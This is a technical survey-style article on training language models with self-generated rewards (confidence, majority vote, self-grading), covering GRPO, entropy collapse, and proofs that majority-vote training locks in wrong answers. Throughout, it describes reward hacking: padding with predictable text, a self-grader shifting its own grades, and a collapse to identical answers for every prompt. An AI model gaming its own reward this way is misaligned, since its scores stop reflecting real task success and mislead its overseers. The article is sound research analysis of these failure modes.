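# Entropy collapse and instability in training with self-generated rewards

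## How a model is trained on its own judgements

Training with self-generated rewards is a form of reinforcement learning in which a language model learns from its own judgements. The model answers a question several times, each answer receives a reward, and an update makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. The reward is based on how confident the model was, how often its answers agree, or a grade the model gives its own work, rather than on a known solution. Early in training, this often raises accuracy about as much as training on known solutions does, but in many longer runs accuracy later falls while the self-assigned reward keeps rising.

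### One training step

A language model reads a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. It generates a response by drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers write it $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and call a model described this way a *policy*. A *sample*, which many papers call a "rollout", is one complete response that the policy produces during training.

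Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, fit this into the usual vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. When only the outcome counts, every step earns zero except the last, so the quantity to maximise is the average reward of a complete response:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

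One number at the end thus has to serve for a response that may run to thousands of tokens, good steps and bad ones alike. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the parameters, has a simple form, here as in Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right],\qquad A(y)=r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'}\left[r(y')\right]$$

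The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the change to the parameters that would make response $y$ more likely. The *advantage* $A(y)$ sets the size and sign of that change, so a response becomes more likely if its reward is above the policy's average on that prompt and less likely if it is below.

Most of the experiments on self-generated rewards use one recipe for estimating the advantage, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which the company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, estimated the average reward with a second network about as large as the policy. GRPO drops that network. For each prompt it draws a group of $G$ samples, scores them, and measures each score against its own group:

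$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of sample $i$ then receives the same advantage $\hat A_i$, and the update raises the probabilities of those tokens if $\hat A_i$ is positive and lowers them if it is negative.

GRPO limits how far the policy moves in two ways. It clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, so that pushing the ratio beyond $1\pm\varepsilon$ in the favoured direction brings no further gain. It also subtracts a *KL penalty*, $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the policy and a reference model, usually the model before this training. Clipping does little when there is only one update per batch of samples, as in *DeepSeekMath*, because the ratio is still 1 when that update is computed. The KL penalty is then the main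 restraint, and its strength varies a lot between experiments. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.04 with 64 samples per question. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) used 0.005 with 8 samples, and Shafayat's team used 0.001 with 32 in a close relative of GRPO. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao et al., 2026) left out the penalty.

If all samples in a group earn the same reward, they can't be ranked and the model learns nothing from the group. The training recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore uses only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect sample, and *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) applies a similar filter to a confidence-based reward. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. Eight scores that differ by hundredths produce the same advantages as eight scores with the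 same relative spacing that differ by tens. This is mostly harmless when the reward is 0 or 1, but a continuous measure of confidence nearly always differs between samples, and GRPO turns even a trivial difference into a full-sized update.

### Why anyone would do without known answers

A *verified reward* comes from an outside check. In mathematics it is 1 if the final answer matches the known answer $a^*$ and 0 otherwise; in programming it depends on whether the code passes its tests. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the usual setup, as described in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), the model writes out its reasoning, gives a final answer, and receives a reward based on how closely that answer matches the true one.

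Reference answers and tests cost money to produce. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, point out that mathematics needs experts to write solutions, while code needs thorough test suites and an environment in which to run them. Jin's team adds that tests for whole software repositories, or for agents that work through many steps, may be missing or unreliable. In other fields there may be no rule for checking an answer. He (2026), in a set of slides titled *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, lists coding, mathematics and physics as areas with rule-based checks, and creative writing and open-ended questions as areas where another model has to judge. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in the paper of the same name, also argue that as models reach the level of human experts in a specialised domain, reliable human answers become harder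 to get where they would be most useful.

A *self-generated reward* replaces the outside check with a number computed from the model's own outputs, probabilities or verdicts. Very little else has to change. Zhao's team, for example, kept GRPO and its settings and replaced only the reward. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning from internal feedback, or unsupervised RLVR.

### Rewards from confidence

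A *confidence reward* is a function of the model's token probabilities. Let $p_t$ be the model's distribution over the vocabulary $V$ for the next token at position $t$ in a response of $|y|$ tokens. Jin's team showed that most confidence rewards are averages, over the $|y|$ positions, of some local measure of how peaked $p_t$ is.

*Self-certainty*, the reward that Zhao's team used in a method named Intuitor, is the average KL divergence from the uniform distribution $U$ to the model's distribution:

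$$r_{\text{sc}}=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_t),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_t)=-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{j\in V}\log\left(|V|\,p_t(j)\right)$$

It is zero when all tokens are equally likely and grows as the probability gathers on a few of them.

*Token-level entropy* needs no reference distribution. The reward is the average entropy with its sign reversed:

$$r_{\text{te}}=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H(p_t),\qquad H(p_t)=-\sum_{j\in V}p_t(j)\log p_t(j)$$

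The *average log-probability* looks only at the tokens that the model actually drew:

$$r_{\text{lp}}=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_t(y_t)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Papers often call this measure "trajectory-level entropy", which is easily confused with token-level entropy. Zhang's team added the division by response length. Without it, each additional token could only lower the reward, and long responses would score lower than short ones.

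The *raw probability* has exactly that property. Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, started from the chance that two independent samples come out identical, which is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)^2$, or equivalently the average of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over samples. Hence the reward

$$r_{\text{prob}}=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}p_t(y_t)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Li's team noted that the policy which maximises this average puts all its probability on a single response. The reward also shrinks quickly with length. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a raw probability of about 0.00003. At 200 tokens it is below one in a billion, though the average log-probability per token is the same for both. Li's team found that adding a constant such as 0.1 to the probability improved training. For a long response that constant is far larger than the probability itself,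 so the weights are nearly equal across samples and confidence contributes little to the training.

The *gap between the top two tokens*, or probability disparity, comes from van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*. With $p^{(1)}$ and $p^{(2)}$ for the largest and second-largest probabilities at a position, the reward is

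$$r_{\text{gap}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\left(p_t^{(1)}-p_t^{(2)}\right)$$

where the sum runs over the $M$ tokens of the final answer only. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 give a gap of 0.85, and 0.4 and 0.35 give 0.05. Van Niekerk's team did not feed this number to GRPO. They took ten responses per prompt from a frozen copy of the model, ranked them by the gap, and trained on the ranking. Jin's team later applied the gap to every token of the response and used it directly as a reward, which is a different experiment under the same name.

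A toy vocabulary of four tokens shows how the measures part ways.

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty | Entropy, sign reversed | Log-probability of the top token | Top-two gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | −1.39 | −1.39 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.43 | −0.94 | −0.36 | 0.6 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | −0.17 | −0.03 | 0.96 |
| 0.997, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 3.80 | −0.02 | −0.003 | 0.996 |

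All four rise together, but between the last two rows three of them have almost no room left to increase, while self-certainty nearly doubles. Self-certainty averages over the whole vocabulary, so it keeps growing as unlikely tokens become even less likely, and it has no upper limit.

Averaging a score over token positions lets a model raise it by adding predictable text. If 100 tokens of reasoning have an average log-probability of −0.5, adding 100 tokens of repetition at −0.01 each raises the average to about −0.26 without improving the answer. Zhao's team chose self-certainty partly because earlier work had found it less biased towards long responses than entropy-based measures. But that work used the measures to choose among finished responses, and training a model to produce high scores is a more demanding test.

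The case for all these rewards is that models have been observed to be less confident, on average, on problems they get wrong. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) makes the stronger claim that an instruction-tuned model already has reasoning abilities that lowering entropy will bring out. It also claims that Intuitor avoids reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the task better) because the current policy, rather than a frozen copy, computes the confidence. But the current policy is also the one being trained, so it is not obvious why this would stop it from becoming confident for bad reasons.

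### Rewards from agreement

An *agreement reward* goes to samples that reach the same final answer as most others. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the best-known version, test-time reinforcement learning. The model draws $K$ samples, a small program extracts the final answer $a_k$ from each, and the commonest answer becomes the *pseudo-label*, which training then treats as correct:

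$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1[a_k=a],\qquad r_k=\mathbf 1[a_k=\hat a]$$

Here $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if not. Zuo's team drew 64 samples for the vote and trained on 32 of them. Zhao's team note in a footnote that the vote is strictly a plurality rule, since the most common answer wins even with less than half the votes. It is still usually called a "majority vote".

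Suppose eight samples give the answers 12, 12, 12, 7, 7, 12, 5 and 12, and the correct answer is 7. The majority vote is 12. The table shows the reward and GRPO advantage each answer would get from the vote and from a check against the correct answer.

| Answer | Samples | Reward from the vote | Advantage | Reward from a true check | Advantage | Rewards equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 1 | +0.77 | 0 | −0.58 | no |
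| 7 | 2 | 0 | −1.29 | 1 | +1.73 | no |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | −1.29 | 0 | −0.58 | yes |

The five wrong samples get the reward, and the update makes the two correct ones less likely. *Reward accuracy* is the share of samples whose self-generated reward matches the reward from a check against the correct answer. Here the two rewards match only for the single sample that answered 5, so reward accuracy is 1/8.

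When the vote picks the right answer, reward accuracy on that prompt is 1, because every sample gets the reward the true check would have given. When it picks a wrong one, reward accuracy is the share of samples that gave neither the picked answer nor the correct one. Accuracy on a single prompt can therefore drop from 1 to nearly 0 when one or two samples switch answers. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes the reward as reliable only while the correct answer holds the majority. The paper measures agreement with the winning answer as a *match rate*, which is 5/8 in this case. Because the match rate doesn't use labels, it can be as high for a wrong consensus as for a right one.

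An unlucky draw may also explain the vote for 12. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two sources of error. The answer the policy is most likely to give may be wrong, or that answer may be right but lose the vote in a particular set of samples. Drawing more samples only helps in the second case, and eight answers are too few to tell which case this is.

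The reward can also be partial. EMPO, which He's team include in their catalogue of agreement rewards, uses a program to group responses by meaning and gives each response a reward equal to the fraction of all responses in its cluster. In the example, every 12 would receive 5/8, every 7 would receive 2/8 and the 5 would receive 1/8, so the correct answer would still earn some reward. But every version of the agreement reward needs answers that a program can compare. Two correct pieces of code may look nothing alike, so Jin's team doubted that voting would carry over to code and tested only confidence rewards.

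### Rewards from the model's own grade

With a *self-graded reward*, the model answers the question and then receives a second prompt, which contains the question, the answer and an instruction to judge it. It writes a score $g$, say from 1 to 10, or a verdict of correct or incorrect, which counts as 1 or 0. The reward is simply what it wrote:

$$r(x,y)=g,\qquad g\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\,y,\,\text{grading instruction})$$

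Self-grading can be used on more tasks than voting, because a model can grade an essay, which has no final answer to count. It also differs from a confidence reward because the score is text that the model writes after reading its answer. A model can therefore give full marks to an answer it wrote with low confidence.

This method is vulnerable because the same parameters produce both the answer and the grade. Training may raise the average $g$ by improving the answers, by producing answers that score higher without being better, or by shifting the grading itself, since each update to the policy also changes the grader. The scores are also coarse. If the model gives all eight samples a 9, the scores have no spread and GRPO gets no training signal from the group. He et al. left general self-rewarding methods of this kind out of their comparison, so the most systematic study of self-generated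 rewards provides little direct evidence about them.

### Where the idea came from

Learning from one's own confident guesses is older than language models. He's team trace confidence rewards to semi-supervised learning, where a classifier has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. This work assumed that the boundary between two classes should run through regions with few examples. In 2004 Grandvalet and Bengio applied that assumption in entropy minimisation, which penalises uncertain predictions on the unlabelled examples, and in 2013 Lee used the classifier's own most confident class as a pseudo-label. By 2020 researchers were applying the same principle at test time, adapting an image classifier to the data it had to classify. A language model has many more ways of becoming certain than a classifier, which does not choose its inputs, because the model writes most of the text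 over which its confidence is later measured. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists as more recent precursors fine-tuning on self-consistent answers in 2023 and the self-rewarding language models of Yuan and colleagues in 2024, which judged their own responses. Shafayat's team observed that such work usually went through one or a few rounds of training. In 2025 researchers began recomputing the reward at every step of a reinforcement-learning run. TTRL appeared in April 2025, followed by papers on voting and on entropy in May, raw probability in June and the top-two gap in July. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, the question of when label-free training works was still unsettled by October 2026.

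### What the experiments measure

*Policy entropy* is the average of $H(p_t)$ over prompts, samples and positions, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is 0 when the model gives one token probability 1 at every position, and for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it could in principle reach 11.5. Zhang's paper defines the token-entropy reward as the negative of policy entropy, computed for each sample. Falling entropy in a run with that reward therefore shows that the optimiser has increased the reward, and is not separate evidence about the quality of the reasoning.

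*Answer entropy* measures the spread of final answers to one prompt. It is $-\sum_a q(a)\log q(a)$, where $q(a)$ is the share of samples that give answer $a$. For the eight samples above, with shares of 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8, it is 0.90 nats, and it would be 0 if all eight gave 12. One entropy can be high while the other is low. Shafayat's team found that after one run had collapsed, the model wrote long stretches of nearly random tokens and then the same final answer whatever the prompt. A plot of either entropy alone would have been misleading.

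*Response length* is the number of tokens in a response. Researchers cap it in experiments. Zuo's team used a cap of 3,072 tokens for most models, and Jin's team used 8,192. A response that reaches the cap before giving its final answer counts as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound.

*Accuracy* is the share of responses with the correct final answer, preferably on questions not used in training. Papers compute it in different ways, so their figures are not interchangeable. For their main results, Zuo's team report "pass@1", the average over 16 samples per question. Zhao's team use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives one response per question. A third option is to score only the voted answer. In the example, accuracy by sampling is 2/8 and accuracy by voting is 0. A method that makes samples more alike can raise accuracy by sampling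 even if the model solves no question that a vote among its earlier samples would have missed.

Computing reward accuracy requires the true answers, which the experimenters use only to monitor the run, not to train the model. He's threshold for collapse is a reward accuracy below 1%. The measure suits rewards of 0 or 1, which can be compared directly with a verdict of incorrect or correct. A self-certainty score of 2.08 can't match either verdict, so studies of confidence rewards use looser measures. He's slides track whether the sample with the highest reward is correct, and Jin and colleagues measure how much the confidence scores of correct and incorrect solutions overlap.

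## What the mathematics predicts

A training update can raise or lower entropy, depending on which tokens it makes more likely. A short calculation shows this for any reward, and a second shows where training ends up if majority votes supply the reward at every step. Both use a simpler model in place of the real one.

### Which updates lower entropy

At each position a language model computes a number for every token, its *logit* $\theta_a$, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi(a)=e^{\theta_a}/\sum_b e^{\theta_b}$. Suppose an update adds $\Delta_a$ to the logit of token $a$. To first order, the probability of that token changes by $\pi(a)(\Delta_a-\bar\Delta)$, where $\bar\Delta$ is the average of the additions, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore changes nothing. Putting these changes into $H=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$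 gives the change in entropy:

$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_a\pi(a)\,(\Delta_a-\bar\Delta)\log\pi(a)=-\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\left(\log\pi(a),\,\Delta_a\right)$$

The covariance lemma, which Zhang and colleagues credit to a 2025 post by Liu and a paper by Cui and colleagues, relates the change in entropy to the covariance between a token's log-probability and the amount training adds to its logit. If the larger additions go to tokens that were already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. If they go to unlikely tokens, entropy rises.

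Two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 have an entropy of 0.50 nats. Adding 0.5 to the logit of the more likely token changes the probabilities to 0.87 and 0.13, and entropy falls to 0.39. Adding 0.5 to the other logit instead gives 0.71 and 0.29, and entropy rises to 0.60. The covariance is 0.111 in the first case and −0.111 in the second, so the lemma predicts entropies of 0.39 and 0.61, which is close for an update of this size.

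The lemma holds whether or not the more likely token is correct. If the correct token is the one with probability 0.2, a verified reward raises entropy until the two tokens are equally likely, where entropy is 0.69 nats, and lowers it after that. A reward that favours the token that is already more likely lowers entropy from the first update.

The lemma assumes a *tabular softmax policy*, which has a separate logit for every token after every possible preceding text, so updating the logits after one text doesn't change those after any other. Real models share their parameters across all texts. According to *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), researchers make this assumption because dependencies between tokens make the exact entropy change of a large model intractable to compute. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy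 is lost as a result. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) criticises the estimate by Cui and colleagues as distorted because it treats different states (prompts plus the tokens so far) as equivalent.

The lemma has another gap, unrelated to shared parameters. It averages over texts the policy wrote before the update, but the update also changes which texts the policy writes next. A model can become more certain at every position in its earlier texts and still drift towards texts where it is very uncertain. I would trust the lemma for the direction of one small step, but much less for the course of a whole run.

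### Three propositions about confidence rewards

Zhang and colleagues argue that three confidence rewards all lower policy entropy, under different assumptions.

When the reward is based on token-level entropy, the average reward is by definition minus the policy entropy, so maximising the reward minimises the entropy. This requires no assumption about the policy.

The analysis of *self-certainty* assumes a tabular softmax policy and treats a whole response as one choice from the set $\mathcal Y$ of possible responses. The derivative of $\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,\pi)$ with respect to the logit of response $y$ is $\pi(y)-1/|\mathcal Y|$, so a gradient step on the reward raises the logits of responses that are more likely than average and lowers the others. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the covariance of $\log\pi$ and $\pi$ is never negative, so by the lemma entropy falls unless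 all the responses are equally likely.

For the *average log-probability* they add the assumption that training uses the natural policy gradient, a method that limits an update by how far it moves the model's probabilities instead of its parameters. For a tabular softmax policy, the next policy is the distribution $p$ that solves

$$\max_p\ \sum_a p(a)A(a)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_k)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\pi_{k+1}(a)\propto\pi_k(a)\,e^{\eta A(a)}$$

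where $\eta$ is the step size. Each logit changes by $\eta$ times the advantage, and the lemma then gives an entropy change of $-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log\pi,A)$. The reward is itself $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ divided by the response length, so they take the covariance to be positive.

Two of these proofs describe a different update from the one GRPO makes. For self-certainty, Zhang's team differentiate the reward itself, and the equivalence for token-level entropy also concerns an objective in which the reward changes with the parameters. GRPO treats each sample's reward as a fixed number and changes only how likely the samples are. When a response is one token long, entropy and self-certainty depend on the whole distribution at that position, so every sample earns the same reward whichever token it drew, every advantage is zero, and GRPO changes nothing. In longer responses, a token becomes more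 likely if the model is confident about the text that follows it. Such a token need not have been likely beforehand, so the covariance at that position can have either sign.

The proposition about average log-probability has a different limitation, since it is guaranteed only for samples of equal length. Predictable padding raises a response's average log-probability, but each added token makes the whole response slightly less likely. The covariance between average and total log-probability is therefore negative across the padded and unpadded versions, and the update moves probability towards the less likely, padded version.

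### What repeated majority votes do

He and colleagues start from an objective with a KL penalty, $\mathbb E[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It has the same form as the natural-gradient problem above, with $\beta$ in place of $1/\eta$, and so has the same kind of solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With majority-vote rewards, and before normalisation, the update multiplies the probability of every response that gives the winning answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the others as they were. If $p$ is the total probability of the winning answer, then

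$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p},\qquad\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The optimal update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. He et al. then use the new policy as the reference for the next round, and the odds grow by the same factor again.

Suppose that $\beta = 1$, so the factor is 2.72, and that on some prompt the model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.40, the right answer with probability 0.35, and another wrong answer with probability 0.25.

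| Update | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other answer | Answer entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The average self-generated reward equals the probability of the majority answer, so it rises from 0.40 to 0.93 while accuracy falls from 35% to 4%. Reward accuracy, which here equals the share of the third answer, falls from 0.25 to 0.03. If the right answer had started at 0.40, it would have risen to 0.93 by the same arithmetic, so the initial five-point lead determines which answer becomes dominant.

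Other papers have reached similar results by different methods. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proposition that, under a majority reward, the probability of the initially most likely response goes to 1, whether or not that response is correct. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves such a limit for a finite set of outputs that all have nonzero initial probability, with a single most likely one. The proof uses the expected reward and ignores sampling noise.

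*Co-RL* (2026) deals with the case of two possible answers without supposing that updates reach an optimum. Let $p$ be the probability of one of them and $C$ the number of samples, out of $K$, that give it. With GRPO's normalisation the expected change is

$$\dot p=\eta\,p(1-p)\;\mathbb E_{C\sim\mathrm{Bin}(K,p)}\left[\mathrm{sign}\!\left(C-\tfrac K2\right)\frac{\sqrt{C(K-C)}}{K}\right]$$

The square-root term is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The expectation is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below, so the leading answer gains on average.

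He and colleagues also extend the argument to confidence rewards, in what they call a proof sketch. With the average log-probability as reward and responses of equal length $n$, the optimal update raises each response's probability to the power $1+1/(\beta n)$ before normalising. For $\beta=0.005$ and 1,000 tokens, the power is 1.2. Odds of 1.5 to 1 between two responses would become 1.6 to 1 after one such update and 12 to 1 after ten. With the raw probability as reward, the update instead multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\pi(y\mid x)/\beta}$ before normalising, and this factor is practically 1 for a long response. Any sharpening from that reward in a GRPO run must come from the division by the group's standard deviation, which the formula omits.

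The sketch assumes that more likely responses earn higher rewards. As shown above, padding violates this assumption for the average log-probability, and He et al. say that self-certainty needs a separate analysis. The argument also doesn't cover self-graded rewards, which need their own proof.

If the reference moves with the policy, the $\beta$ in these formulas behaves like the inverse of a step size, not like the KL penalty in a training script. He's default runs had no KL penalty. An ordinary KL penalty measures distance from a fixed model. *SIMIT* (2026) finds that with a fixed reference, a correct minority answer still loses probability, but further updates do not reduce it further. In the example, the wrong answer would go to 0.64 and the right one to 0.21, and both would stay there.

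That is reassuring only if $\beta$ is large. At DeepSeek's value of 0.04, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 70 billion, so even with a fixed reference the optimum gives all the other answers a combined probability of only about two in a hundred billion. Keeping the majority answer's probability at 0.64 would require a penalty about as strong as the reward.

### Do the assumptions suffice?

The theorem of He and colleagues assumes that the majority answer never changes and that $p$ rises at every update. Under these assumptions, $p$ converges to 1 geometrically, with each update multiplying the remaining distance to 1 by $e^{-1/\beta}$.

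A quantity can rise forever without reaching 1. The sequence 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, in which each gain is half the one before, satisfies the assumption and stops at 0.60. The proof in their appendix quietly uses something stronger, namely that each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance from $p$ to the optimum $p^*$. Write $f_k$ for the fraction covered at update $k$, $d_k=1-p_k$ for the distance to 1, and $\alpha=e^{1/\beta}$. Then

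$$d_{k+1}=d_k\left(1-f_k\,\frac{(\alpha-1)\,p_k}{1+(\alpha-1)\,p_k}\right)$$

When $f_k$ is bounded away from zero, $d_k$ does go to zero, but the appendix's proof contains an error. It uses the bracket's limit as $p \to 1$ as an upper bound, although the bracket is larger at every smaller $p$. This is easy to fix. Because $p_k$ never falls below $p_0$, the bracket evaluated at $p_0$, with $f_k$ replaced by the smallest allowed fraction, is a valid bound for all later updates.

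So convergence still holds, but not necessarily at the stated rate. The factor $e^{-1/\beta}$ appears only if every update reaches the optimum, and even then only as $p$ approaches 1. In the worked example, where every update reaches the optimum, successive updates multiply the distance $1-p$ by 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41, approaching 0.37. If each update covers only a tenth of the way to the optimum, the limiting factor is 0.94. Reducing the remaining distance to a tenth then takes about 35 updates instead of two or three.

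Whether real updates cover a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the optimum is an empirical question. With plain gradient ascent on a tabular softmax policy, the fraction shrinks towards zero, because near $p=1$ each gain is proportional to $(1-p)^2$ while the distance is proportional to $1-p$. The majority answer still approaches probability 1, but the distance falls roughly as one over the number of updates. The *Co-RL* equation behaves the same way, because nearly all groups become unanimous and a unanimous group produces no update.

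He and colleagues checked their assumptions on four mathematics problems, training on one at a time for 50 steps with 1,024 samples per step. The winning answer stayed the same throughout. Its share rose at each of the first ten steps and went from 7–15% at the start to 98.5–99.8% at the end. By my calculation from their figures, the gap between this share and 1 shrank by 8–12% per step between steps 20 and 50. This decline is roughly geometric, which is better than the tabular case suggests, but it is much slower than the factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per step for the penalties used in practice. At $\beta=0.04$, that factor would almost eliminate the gap in a single step.

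The assumption of a stable majority is the more fragile one, since ordinary runs use 8 to 64 samples. In the earlier example, a wrong answer has probability 0.40, the right one has 0.35, and the remaining quarter is spread over many different answers. Among eight samples, the right answer gets more votes than the wrong one in about 36% of draws, and the two tie in another 16%. If the right answer wins the first vote, the optimal update with $\beta=1$ raises its probability to 0.59 and lowers the wrong one's to 0.25, and the process then moves towards the right answer. Even with 1,024 samples, the right answer gets more votes than the wrong one about 3% of the time.

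*The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes voting as a race between the leading answers and stresses that the result is random even when the steps are small. *SIMIT* shows that if the leading answer wins the vote, its lead over each competitor stays at least as large as it was at the start. This gives a lower bound on the chance that a concentrated majority survives every round. The theorem is therefore a fair guide for prompts on which one answer dominates. When the leading answers are close, it describes what happens after the first few votes have picked a winner.

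### One prompt at a time

In the limit, the policy for a prompt with majority answer $\hat a$ is

$$\pi_\infty(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y':\,\mathrm{ans}(y')=\hat a}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\ \text{ if }\mathrm{ans}(y)=\hat a,\quad\text{and }0\text{ otherwise}$$

Training with self-generated rewards can fix the answer without fixing its wording. Suppose the wrong answer starts with probability 0.40, split equally among four differently worded responses. In the limit, the model always gives the wrong answer, and each of the four responses has probability 0.25. Answer entropy is then zero, but the entropy over whole responses is still 1.39 nats, and policy entropy need not be zero either.

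But the formula doesn't explain the near-random text that Shafayat and colleagues found after the collapse. It doesn't change the relative probabilities of the responses that lead to $\hat a$, so the model should keep writing the same kind of reasoning as before.

The theorem also predicts accuracy. Each prompt ends with accuracy 1 or 0, depending on whether its initial majority answer was right, so final accuracy over a set of prompts should equal the accuracy of a majority vote by the model before training. Sampling accuracy is often lower than that, so the theorem explains an early gain, but it explains a fall below the starting accuracy only if voting was less accurate than sampling to begin with.

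Results from real runs fall both above and below this prediction. He and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models with majority votes on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, for 100 passes over the set. After training, the smaller model's average accuracy was 48.9%, compared with 37.3% for a vote among 1,024 samples from the untrained model. The larger model's average was 68.1%, compared with 50.8% for the vote. The smaller model's 11.6-point gap amounts to only three or four problems, but both trained models did better than the vote.

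In a contrasting experiment, they computed rewards once, from votes over eight samples for each of 1,024 prompts, and kept those rewards fixed for 1,024 updates. The average reward reached 1.0, and accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell to zero. They interpret this as confirmation that the limit is reachable. The reward result supports that, but the formula covers only the training prompts and does not imply that a model will fail on other problems.

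This analysis leaves out the fact that a real model has no separate table row for each prompt, so an update for one question changes the answers to others, for better or worse. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* points out the same gap in existing explanations, including He's, and examines whether the errors in the rewards have a component that is common to a whole batch. Errors that push the parameters in unrelated directions largely cancel, while errors with a common direction add up. This would also make the number of training problems matter, and He's team did find that very small sets avoided collapse.

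*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) works out a small model of such coupling. Each problem has two possible answers, + and −, and a logit $z$ that is positive when the model leans to +. Half the problems lean each way, equally strongly. Without any disturbance, each problem sharpens towards its own answer, as in He's theorem. Now add a small shift $w$ towards + that all the problems share. To leading order it evolves as

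$$\dot w=\eta\lambda^2\,\langle F'(z)\rangle\,w$$

where $F(z)$ is the speed at which a problem with logit $z$ sharpens, $\lambda$ is the strength of the coupling, and the brackets denote an average over problems. The shift grows as long as $\langle F'(z)\rangle$ is positive, meaning that more confident problems sharpen faster. In that phase the shared push speeds up the problems that lean to + and slows down the others.

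The *Co-RL* equation can supply a concrete $F$. For votes among three samples, the speed in logits is proportional to $p(1-p)(2p-1)$, which increases until the favoured answer has a probability of 0.79 and then decreases. Problems below that level amplify a common bias, while those above it damp it. Even if the shift grows, collapse may not follow, because sharpening may carry the problems out of the sensitive range before the shift is large enough to flip any answers. Each problem then keeps its own answer.

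### The same answer to every question

Shafayat and colleagues observe that the agreement reward encourages consistency whether or not the answers are correct. A policy that gives the same response to every prompt has perfect agreement on each one, so it earns the maximum reward regardless of the prompt. They therefore expect that continued training can end in such a policy, especially if it is easier to learn than the actual task.

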